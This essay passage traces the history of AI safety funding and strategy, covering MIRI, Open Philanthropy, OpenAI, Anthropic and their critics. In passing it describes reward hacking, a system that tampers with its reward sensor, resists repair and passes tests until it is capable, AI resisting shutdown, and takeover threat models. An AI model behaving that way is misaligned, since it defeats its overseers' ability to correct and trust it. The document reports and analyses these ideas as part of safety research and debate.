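Dewey was still sceptical in 2017. He thought the approach had won over few AI researchers, and he had more hope for AIs that learn to reason from people. But the same year Open Philanthropy increased its support to $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. Most of the advisers' opinions were still unfavourable, but Open Philanthropy now saw a stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". In 2019 it gave another $2,652,500 over two years, bringing the three grants to $6.9 million.

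The funding was large for research that most of the funder's advisers doubted, but it makes sense if a funder supports many unusual projects and expects most of them to fail. Karnofsky had warned in 2011 against relying on a small chance of a huge benefit, but here the estimate of that chance was based on an expert's reading of actual results, which is better evidence than a guess.

### How MIRI gave up on its research

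In 2017, MIRI's leaders became more worried that AGI might arrive soon, and they moved most of their effort to a new programme that needed more engineering. Their goal was to build a minimal aligned AGI, just capable enough to end the period in which any careless project could cause a disaster. This was less ambitious than the 2004 plan for a superintelligence that would act on the wishes of all humanity, but both plans relied on one safe AI to deal with the danger from all the others.

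From 2018 MIRI kept most of its new results private by default, because ideas that help people align an AGI might also help them build one. Secrecy reduces that risk, but it also gives up most of the benefits that Ord and Muehlhauser had in mind, because outsiders can't build on work they haven't seen and funders can't have it reviewed. Secrecy makes most sense for an organisation that expects to use the results itself, and by then large companies were far ahead of MIRI in building AI.

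In December 2020 Nate Soares, who had taken over from Muehlhauser in 2015, wrote that the research push had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI spent the next two years looking for other plans but found none it believed in. Meanwhile, it supported its older research on a smaller scale and wrote up its views. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new strategy of "death with dignity", ostensibly as a joke (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

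In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Later that year, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, both its own and the wider field's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

Several former MIRI researchers wanted to continue the mathematical work. They set up a network for agent foundations and applied for funding, but got relatively little, according to a comment on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter. Few others are doing this work, which may yet turn out to matter. One MIRI employee, commenting on its 2025 fundraiser, still called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time", because its ideas had become central to how people in AI discuss agency. Influence on other researchers doesn't show that the ideas have made any AI system safer.

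### Why MIRI wants a halt

MIRI now argues roughly as follows:

1. An AI much more intelligent than people, built with anything like present methods, would probably kill everyone.
2. Companies may build one within years.
3. Researchers would need far longer than that to solve alignment.
4. So the research can succeed only if governments stop the development of such AI for as long as it takes.

Soares and Yudkowsky defended the first step in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose title they mean literally. They describe modern AIs as "grown, not crafted", meaning that engineers train them without designing or understanding what goes on inside.

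MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, and their median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, told a US Senate forum that people could probably solve alignment eventually, but that it might take generations.

Suppose alignment needs 60 more years of research at the present rate and AGI is nine years away. Researchers would have to work nearly seven times as fast to finish in time. Doubling the budget wouldn't come close, especially if much of the work has to be done in sequence. A halt of about 50 years would let them finish at the present rate. But if alignment needs only 12 more years, they would have to work just a third faster, and a donor could reasonably pay for more research and leave the politics to others. So the case for a halt depends heavily on how hard alignment is.

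MIRI's own lack of progress is weak evidence about whether other approaches will fail, because most of Open Philanthropy's advisers thought that the problems it worked on were not the crucial ones. MIRI replies that most other researchers work on topics unrelated to the central difficulty, or make assumptions that remove it. Nobody has found a test of this that both sides accept.

Yudkowsky's support for a worldwide halt is a large change from 2008, when he thought strategies requiring everyone's cooperation never worked. MIRI admitted in 2024 that a halt had obvious difficulties, and that it used to have more hope in using an aligned AI to stop the spread of dangerous ones. It changed its mind because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public and politicians took the danger more seriously in 2023 than it had expected. It still thought a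 policy campaign was "very unlikely to save us", though less unlikely to than anything else it knew of.

AI development has also become easier for governments to control. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that the raw materials for AI were in every wristwatch, so governments couldn't guard them. The most capable AIs now need huge numbers of specialised chips in large data centres, and MIRI's governance researchers study how governments could monitor them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement that would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe applications. If countries aren't ready for that, MIRI wants them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose a halt later. Both plans become harder to carry out if better methods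 let people build dangerous AIs with far fewer chips.

Soares and Yudkowsky think humans shouldn't attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence, and should use the extra time to enhance themselves first, for example by uploading their minds to computers. In 2006 Yudkowsky had thought it would be easier to build an AI than to do this. He has come close to Wei Dai's 2004 position, including the need for a long delay.

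### Dissent and outside replies

Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed in a footnote to the 2024 announcement. She accepted that MIRI could help with policy in the short term, but thought that it was best at research and should hire more people to do experiments. She argued that regulators didn't know how to measure whether a model was safe, and that MIRI could help them set standards. She thought that technical evidence would persuade government advisers and company leaders better than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. For the next one to three years, she thought that influencing companies was more promising than hoping for substantial regulation.

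Nearly three years later, there is still no international halt, but the idea has gone further than she might have expected. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that, by September 2026, bills in the United States and the United Kingdom sought to ban superintelligent AI. Her argument is also easier to combine with MIRI's than the dispute suggests, because an agreement to stop at a dangerous level of ability requires somebody to measure the danger.

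Other critics doubt MIRI's judgement. A commenter on its 2024 communications strategy pointed out that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a self-improving AI, dismissed neural networks and played down the importance of computing power. These mistakes are good reason to distrust his more detailed predictions. They do less to weaken his general worry about AI, since he had always considered neural networks a bad basis for a safe system. But it is suspicious when a forecaster is wrong about how a technology will develop and then becomes more confident of the same conclusion.

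Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, made a similar complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As the title of *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* suggests, the company thinks no evidence could count against the book's case. Mechanize has an obvious interest here, but the problem is real. If models behave well, MIRI can say they aren't yet powerful enough to be dangerous, and if they behave badly, this supports the book. The behaviour of today's models could still be informative if MIRI said in advance how it expected models to behave as they became more capable.

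Shariatmadari (2025) noted in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* that Yudkowsky had once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but added that a person can be overconfident and a serial prophet of doom and still be right. This is the fairest of the replies, because the case for a halt doesn't depend on the book's near-certainty. A government that put the risk at 10% would have a strong reason to want a halt if other countries would keep to it.

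### MIRI in 2026

In May, MIRI (2026) repeated that catastrophe was the most likely result if anyone built superhuman AI with present methods. Its governance team published six new papers in the first half of the year, and it has started a news service about AI. In the autumn it launched an advertising campaign against superintelligence. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) objected that the campaign's film doesn't define superintelligence or explain why it would threaten anyone, so the film mostly persuades viewers that human extinction would be bad.

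Donors were slow to support the new strategy. MIRI's fundraiser at the end of 2025, its first in six years, brought in $3.4 million of the $6 million it wanted, including matching funds. Further large gifts then roughly tripled its reserves, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). One commenter on the fundraiser asked why a donor who cares about results should choose MIRI over other groups working on AI policy. That question was easier to answer in 2011, when the Institute could still call itself the only organisation devoted to AI risk.

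MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, four times its budget at the time of Open Philanthropy's first review. The largest share was for outreach, and most of what it counted as research was about governance. It still pays for "a small amount" of technical alignment work.

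## How funders and AI researchers took up the case, and who objected

MIRI's mathematics won over few AI researchers. Between 2014 and 2016, others restated the case for safety research in forms that universities, companies and large funders could accept, and the field began to grow.

### *Superintelligence*

The core argument of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) starts from two ideas that he and Yudkowsky had put forward years earlier, that the first superintelligence might shape the whole future and that its intelligence would not give it good values. The book adds that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to collect resources and remove threats. Because people may be threats and are made of useful atoms, Bostrom concluded that humanity could easily become extinct. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) quotes this core argument.

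In the last chapters of Superintelligence, on what to do about the risk, Bostrom started from the idea that a discovery mostly makes information available earlier, which is often worth little. He quoted a colleague's remark that a Fields Medal shows the winner could have done something important and didn't. He considered early answers more valuable when people need them before superintelligence arrives, because they may be no use afterward.

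According to *Superintelligence 29*, the final post of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, he wanted projects that look good on many different assumptions and where extra effort makes a large difference. His first priorities were strategic analysis, especially the search for "crucial considerations" (ideas that could show that a helpful-looking project does harm), and building a community of researchers and donors able to act on such ideas. He listed technical safety research after these, among other measures that might be cost-effective.

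This order is cautious for someone who thought extinction was likely, but it makes sense if people might be wrong about whether their work helps or hurts. One member of the reading group objected that preferring projects that look good on every assumption is just a dislike of uncertainty, unless people tend to overrate their projects' benefits and underrate the harms. The same member thought people probably do.

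### The open letter and Musk's $10 million

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer organisation led by the physicist Max Tegmark, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Its accompanying open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, called for more research on making AI systems "do what we want them to do". More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and over 8,000 people eventually signed. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three founders of DeepMind, and both Yudkowsky and Goertzel.

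Yudkowsky and Goertzel could sign the same letter because it committed them to very little and didn't mention superintelligence or extinction. Later that year Goertzel (2015), in an article also called *Superintelligence*, described Bostrom as wanting heavy regulation and perhaps a small set of government-approved researchers, which the signers had not asked for.

GiveWell wasn't sure how many of the signers thought that losing control of advanced AI was a problem worth researching, but it argued that their signatures were a reason for concern either way. Either experts were worried, or they had signed without looking closely, in which case the people best placed to examine the danger might not be doing so. This is a good argument against assuming that experts had quietly studied the danger and dismissed it, but if the signers hadn't looked closely, their signatures are no evidence that the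 danger is real.

The letter came with a longer document of the same name, by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016). About half of it covered near-term issues such as unemployment, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. One of its examples is a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it keeps dumping its dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. On the long term, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark argued that even a "non-negligible" chance of human-level AI justifies a modest investment, just as people insure their homes against an unlikely fire. They noted that Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

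The comparison with insurance leaves out one of the five conditions. A homeowner knows that the insurer will pay after a fire, but nobody had promised that safety research would work, so even a large risk isn't enough to justify funding it.

Within days, the letter brought in $10 million from Elon Musk. Siegel (2015) reported in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* that Musk gave the money because leading AI researchers were saying that safety mattered and he agreed with them. CSER (2015) expected most of it to go to technical research. About 300 teams and individuals applied for the first $6 million, asking for nearly $100 million in total. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 so that the reviewers could fund all the proposals they thought strongest, and 37 projects received grants. Three were about AI systems that learn what people want by watching them, and others covered economics,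 weapons and policy.

Open Philanthropy believed this panel would almost certainly have turned down the extra projects without its money, though some might have found funding elsewhere. It also noticed that deep learning was under-represented among the winners. This may be partly because the organisers had told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out.

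### Safety as a branch of machine learning

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, filled much of that gap. The six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend, and argued that nobody needs to "invoke these extreme scenarios" about superintelligence to discuss them usefully. They described five problems with the help of an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

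- **Side effects.** It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to finish.
- **Reward hacking.** If its reward is for seeing no mess, it switches off its camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** It has to tell rubbish from lost property without asking people about every object.
- **Safe exploration.** While trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** It uses methods in an office that it learned on a factory floor.

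These problems are easy to state, but the obvious solutions often fail. If the designers penalise the robot for every change in the office since it started work, it will try to stop other people from changing anything too. They could instead compare the office with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, but standing still can do harm when the robot is holding up a heavy box. Researchers could test ideas like these on existing systems. Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that nobody could do this with a theory of Friendliness.

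"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" distinguished its research from that of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, which it placed in a "futurist community" whose work had not focused much on modern machine learning. It described its own research as useful against both short-term and long-term risks. A researcher who dismissed the idea of superintelligence could therefore still justify working on reward hacking.

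This restatement made some of the five conditions easier to meet and one harder. The research can be useful even if superintelligence never comes, because small accidents matter too. But the more useful it is for today's products, the more likely somebody would have paid for it anyway. A company that sells cleaning robots, for example, already has a good reason to stop them from breaking vases. Safety research has a large counterfactual impact only if the most dangerous problems need work that companies wouldn't do for their customers.

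### Open Philanthropy's argument in 2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky argued for this using the organization's three criteria.

**Importance.** Karnofsky wrote about "transformative AI" instead of superintelligence. In *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, he defined it roughly as AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such AI need not be general, improve itself or take over the world. He thought there was at least a 10% chance of it arriving within 20 years. He worried about accidents and about misuse by terrorists or authoritarian governments, but didn't think a catastrophic accident was very likely, partly because he expected people to take precautions.

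AI safety research was neglected. Only a few organisations worked on the risks from AI, and few of their staff had much experience in mainstream AI research. Academic researchers had little incentive to take part.

**Tractability** had been his biggest doubt, because he had believed that AI methods would change so much that early work would be irrelevant. He now thought this much less of a problem if transformative AI came within 20 years, because the methods would have less time to change. He had also heard about specific problems that people could work on at once. For example, a system that learns by maximising a reward signal might tamper with its own reward sensor and then resist anyone who tried to repair it. It might not discover how to do this until it was very capable, so it could pass every test before then.

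Unlike Salamon in 2009, he gave no figure for how much of the risk a dollar would remove. He wanted more skilled people thinking about the problem, and argued that this could be valuable even if their first projects led nowhere. That may be true, but it makes failure hard to recognise, because a funder that measures success by the number of new researchers can meet its goal for years without making any AI system safer.

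Karnofsky's team had also asked 35 AI researchers for confidential conversations, and 25 of these had taken place. The team met fewer strong sceptics than it expected. This was weak evidence about opinion in the field, because a few well-known researchers who the team thought might be very sceptical had declined to talk.

### What became of the 2012 objections

That September, Karnofsky explained why he had changed his mind, in a blog post, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), and a longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that any important topic has experts, and that if they didn't support the Institute they must have strong arguments against it. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. Most of their colleagues had no such arguments and were either uninterested or afraid of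 looking unserious.

When Karnofsky skimmed *Superintelligence* before publication, he thought it made much the same case as MIRI, only more clearly, and he expected AI researchers to ignore it or attack it. Instead, the book received a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem. The Puerto Rico conference finally convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined didn't exist.

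His main objections had fared differently by 2016:

| Objection in 2012 | Position by 2016 |
|---|---|
| Few impressive people supported the case | Largely answered |
| People could build tools instead of agents | Weakened, because deep learning made transparent tools look harder to build and agents easier |
| The Institute was badly run | Partly answered, and less important because donors could fund other groups |
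| Early theory would be useless by the time AGI came | Partly answered by shorter forecasts and by problems that researchers could test at once |
| A Friendly AI that nobody had tested would probably fail | Never answered, but less important because most new research didn't aim at such a launch |
| Better AI would do the research far more efficiently | Never answered |
| The work might do harm | Still open, but he now worried mainly about bad publicity and premature regulation |

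One of his reasons for giving up the tool argument was weak. He had noticed that no AI researchers were using it against Bostrom, and took this as a sign that the argument didn't matter much. But he had just concluded that these researchers hadn't thought seriously about the subject, so he could infer little from their silence about which arguments were good. The technical reason in the table was much better, and the later spread of AI agents supports it.

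The last row also shows how far the field has moved since then. In 2016 Karnofsky thought regulation would probably do more harm than good, for instance by slowing the development of useful AI. MIRI now wants governments to stop the most advanced AI development. By 2025 Karnofsky had joined Anthropic and believed that humanity was handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

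### How the agreement came about

In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the field as sociologists might study any group of experts. They looked at four places where its members meet and produce knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A newcomer might read that AI safety is the most important problem, get career advice from people who think so, and then win a prize or grant judged by other members of the community. The newcomer's work then becomes further evidence that serious people care about the problem.

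The events of 2015 and 2016 fit this description quite well. Musk gave money because researchers had signed a letter, and the money brought in more researchers. Four of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems* were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and a grant from the Future of Life Institute's programme supported one of them, Paul Christiano. *Concrete Problems* thanked Karnofsky for helpful discussions, and he later linked to the paper from his own post as a source on the technical problems that made the cause tractable. He listed the risk of an "echo chamber" among his reservations.

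This means that the letter, the grants and the paper are not independent pieces of evidence, though it doesn't show that the four were wrong. They had expertise in machine learning, and in any small field a few people do most of the reviewing and advising. Hinton's later change of mind is stronger evidence because he had a long career and a high reputation outside the community. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger after seeing what recent models could do.

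### Too early to work on

The best-known objection in 2015 came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview that *Superintelligence 29* reproduces, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation there might be a terrible problem in hundreds of years, but nobody could do anything productive about it yet. He thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms, because translation programs had already been trained on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people.

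Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI and had signed the open letter, made a similar argument in 2016. He polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence on when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, none expected it within ten years and 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years. The rest chose "more than 25 years" or "never".

Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that a danger more than 25 years away can still be worth preparing for. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell revised Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars. In his version, humanity is already working on a plan to move to Mars, and nobody has considered what people will breathe there. This is closer to the real situation, because companies were spending heavily on making AI more capable.

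A member of the reading group gave a better answer, arguing that overcrowding on Mars would be obvious long before it became a disaster, but that the moment when AI safety work becomes possible might be hard to recognise and might come too late. The member suggested that sceptics should name in advance the development that would change their minds. Etzioni did this in 2020, when he listed "canaries" that would warn of human-level AI, including AI doctors and self-driving cars, which now carry passengers as taxis in several cities.

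Ng's forecast has proved largely wrong. Better network designs and far more training closed most of the gap in translation within a few years, and leading AI systems now outperform human experts at some kinds of research. His claim that nobody could work productively on the problem in 2015 was partly right, because much of what safety researchers do today requires models that didn't exist then. But early work could be useful if it used the right kind of system. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simple agents on people's judgements of which behaviour was better, and companies later used this method to turn language models into assistants.

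### Present harms and ideology

Other critics thought that the field was working on the wrong problem. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, and the philosopher Émile Torres made the most sweeping version of this argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The name is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their argument has three main parts:

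- The wish to build AGI comes largely from these movements, whose ideas go back to twentieth-century eugenics.
- Talk of safety and of benefiting humanity helps AI companies avoid responsibility for harm they already do, such as discrimination, exploitation of workers and concentration of power.
- Engineers can test a system built for a definite purpose, but nobody can properly test one that is supposed to do everything. Researchers should therefore build systems with defined tasks instead of trying to make AGI safe.

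The history of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true. An AI that resists being switched off would be dangerous no matter who first raised the possibility. The history matters more when an argument depends on personal judgement, such as a writer's estimate of how many people will live in the future and how much their lives are worth. Advocates can avoid relying on such estimates by counting only people alive today, as Salamon and Jones did.

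Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about attention in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. People who read about existential risk from AI became more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them more throughout. The experiments didn't examine how funders or politicians divide their time and money, where the two concerns may compete more directly.

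A narrower complaint is that technical researchers look for the cause of an accident in the wrong place. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the problems from the 2016 paper with real cases. The 2016 paper had sorted accidents by where the technical design went wrong, but the later paper argued that the people and organisations around a system also determine whether it fails. A hospital can misuse an accurate diagnostic program if its staff are too busy to question the results.

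Gebru and Torres's point about testing is the strongest of the three. They strongly disagree with MIRI, but MIRI has reached a similar conclusion in calling for a halt. If they are right, technical research is a poor substitute for not building the system.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI will change the world but expect this to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it with electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned buildings and working methods around them, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread just as slowly through important work, because organisations have to change and mistakes are costly, and that this leaves time to notice and correct problems.

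They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a very capable AI can cause a catastrophe only if people give it enough power or it takes that power itself. In their view, a system that misread its instructions as badly as the paperclip maximiser would fail at much smaller tasks first, so nobody would put it in charge of anything important. They expect people to keep control with ordinary methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on access.

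Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment often can't help against misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the customer will use it to sell shoes or steal passwords. Email filters and better security can stop the theft whichever model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because everyone would depend on those few not to fail.

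The argument about misuse is convincing, but it doesn't apply to an AI agent that does harm nobody asked for. Their confidence about control is harder to accept, because it assumes that organisations won't give an AI much power until it has proved reliable. Karnofsky made nearly the same prediction to Tallinn in 2011, and the spread of AI agents has since contradicted it. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks also wouldn't slow down AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research on the day they finish training it.

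The two approaches conflict more over policy than over research. Someone who is 80% sure that AI is a normal technology still leaves a 20% chance that it is something worse, and alignment research does little harm if it turns out to be unnecessary. A worldwide halt would do a lot of harm if AI is a normal technology, because people would lose decades of benefits.

### Money and staff since 2014

In 2014 MIRI had revenue of $1,237,557 and the Future of Humanity Institute had a budget of about $1 million, a little over $2.2 million in total. The 2015 grant programme awarded about $7.2 million over up to three years, or roughly $2.4 million a year, which was more than the combined 2014 funding of these two organisations, the best known in the field.

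By 2020 Open Philanthropy was giving nearly $30 million a year, about twelve times as much as those grants. Its programme on AI risk eventually listed more than 240 grants. In early 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals, more than five times the whole 2015 programme. The number of people in the field has grown too. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that about 400 people worldwide worked directly on reducing existential risk from AI. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put the number at about 1,100, of whom 600 did technical work.

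These figures weaken the claim that the field is neglected. Suppose, for illustration, that it now has $200 million a year, including company teams, and that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what others already spend. An extra dollar would then do about 1/90 as much good as it did in 2014. If the chance of transformative AI within 20 years has also risen from 10% to 60%, making the work six times as urgent, an extra dollar would still do only about 1/15 as much good as in 2014.

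Advocates usually compare safety spending with all spending on AI, which makes it look much smaller. The largest American technology companies invested more than $300 billion in 2025, much of it in data centres for AI. Even $200 million of safety spending is less than 0.1% of that. The comparison matters if each new model has new faults to find, because the safety work needed then grows with the industry. It matters much less if a method that makes one model safe also works on the next.

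The totals also don't show which problems the money goes to. Companies have commercial reasons to stop a chatbot from insulting customers or an agent from deleting their files, but much weaker reasons to study faults that would appear only in systems more capable than any they sell. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that AI companies might "end up pursuing essentially all relevant angles", which would make charitable funding unnecessary. Donors today are mostly betting that the companies will neglect some of the most important angles.

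## Companies that build advanced AI in order to make it safe

Two of the leading AI companies began with the aim of making AI safe. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015, and a group of its staff left to found Anthropic in 2021. Both companies try to build the most capable AI in the world, and both have defended this as a way to reduce the danger. Their argument has three steps:

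1. Useful safety research needs the most capable models.
2. Somebody will build such models anyway.
3. So careful people should be among the leaders, where they can study the models and influence how everyone else builds them.

This argument resembles Yudkowsky's old plan to build a safe AI before anyone built a careless one, but it requires less, because even without a first-mover effect, a careful company near the front of the field might set an example or pass on its methods. It also departs from the rule Yudkowsky had adopted by 2008, never to proceed without knowing that it is safe to do so.

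### The case for being among the leaders

In May 2015, before they co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman told Elon Musk in an email, later made public in a lawsuit, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought somebody other than Google should do it first. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that arguing for safety and good policy would not be enough, so it had to be at the cutting edge itself. It also promised to stop competing and start helping if another careful project came close to building AGI first, because it feared that the late stages of development would become a race with no time for precautions.

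The fullest defence of the first step is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which gives four reasons for working on the largest models:

- The most serious problems may appear only in models close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. In "debate", for example, two AIs argue and a person judges, which is no use unless the AIs can argue well.
- The main worry is about future models, so researchers need to see how faults and remedies change as models grow.
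- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models can provide convincing evidence of it.

Goertzel had also wanted to learn about safety by experiment, but he planned to start with artificial toddlers and robot butlers. Anthropic's experiments require the most powerful systems available, which cost far more and might do far more harm.

Outside researchers could study such models without building them, if a company gave them access or if they used openly released models that are some months behind. Anthropic answers that research alone isn't enough, because somebody also has to run an organisation that can quickly put the results into real systems. It admitted that this is a difficult trade-off, since its research might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology.

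Nobody has measured the quantities in this trade-off, but invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose the first AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if a careless company builds it and a 10% chance if a careful one does. A careful company that joins the race has a one-in-four chance of finishing first, so it lowers the overall risk by 2.5 percentage points. But it also adds competition, which leaves every company less time for precautions. If this raises everyone's risk by more than 2.5 points, the careful company has made things worse. It can justify a larger increase if its rivals copy its methods. If copying cuts the risk from a careless company by 4 points, the overall risk falls by another 3 points, and the break-even point rises to 5.5.

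### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy accepted a version of the argument early on. OpenAI had asked it about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a much closer relationship in response. According to its *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), OpenAI would get $10 million a year for three years to spend as it chose. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. In the same year, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI an eighth as much, $3.75 million over three years.

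Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than groups that only studied the risks. A respected company could also give safety researchers somewhere to work and make their field more acceptable to other AI researchers. Open Philanthropy found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, so it valued being well placed to react to events more than any particular line of research.

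OpenAI and Open Philanthropy had disagreed about strategy. When OpenAI launched, it wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce the danger or increase it, because developers might need to keep some discoveries secret to prevent accidents and misuse. By the time of the grant, OpenAI also expected to keep some technologies private for safety reasons.

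Open Philanthropy was right about how important OpenAI would become, but it is much less clear whether the grant made OpenAI any safer. OpenAI had other sources of money, so the grant probably did little to speed up its work, and the case for it depended on the board seat. While Karnofsky held the seat, until 2021, OpenAI set up a company that could take outside investment, accepted $1 billion from Microsoft and built GPT-3, then the most capable language model. In November 2023 a later board dismissed Altman and had to take him back within days, which suggests that directors had less control than Open Philanthropy had assumed.

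In an interview quoted in *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, Karnofsky later said that the board seat was meant to help with governance at a crucial early time. He acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did before renewing the grant. That was a good test, but outsiders can't apply it without knowing what the board discussed.

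The people making these judgements were also close to each other. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI employees, Amodei and Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Both Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic did not claim to know how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. It described three scenarios and asked what safety research would be worth in each:

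| Scenario | How hard safety is | Most useful research |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods are largely good enough | Work on misuse, automation and shifts in international power; alignment work mainly brings the benefits sooner |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Finding safe ways to train powerful AI and spreading them to other developers |
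| Pessimistic | Nobody can control an AI much more capable than people | Collecting evidence that safety methods fail, so that the world stops building such AI |

In the easier intermediate cases, Anthropic expected progress from improving methods like Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles. In the harder ones, its best hope was mechanistic interpretability, working out what calculations a neural network performs. Anthropic also distinguished research that makes models behave better, which is worth most if safety is easy, from research that checks whether they really do, which matters more the harder safety is.

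Planning for all three scenarios is a sensible way to spread a research budget under uncertainty. Most of the expected benefit comes from the intermediate scenario, because catastrophe is unlikely in the optimistic one and research can't prevent it in the pessimistic one except by persuading people to stop building advanced AI. But Anthropic pointed out that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until somebody builds a very powerful AI. Interpretability research was supposed to help tell the two apart.

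The plan therefore relies on a company to look for evidence that it should stop selling its main product, and then act on it. In *Anthropic*, a set of public notes on the essay, the software designer Andy Matuschak found the essay unpersuasive because it did not discuss incentives. Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to speed up. Matuschak also saw no explanation of why other companies would pay attention to Anthropic's safety research.

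Anthropic did show restraint with the first version of its model Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and used for safety research instead of releasing. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began offering Claude to the public once it was less far ahead of the models people could already use. The episode shows that a company can give up an early lead, at least when the lead is small. It also supports the second step of the argument, since another company released a similar product only a few months later.

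### Whether somebody would build it anyway

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, questioned the second step a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethical concerns, including human cloning, nuclear power and genetic changes to babies. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Useful inventions can also go undeveloped for years when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

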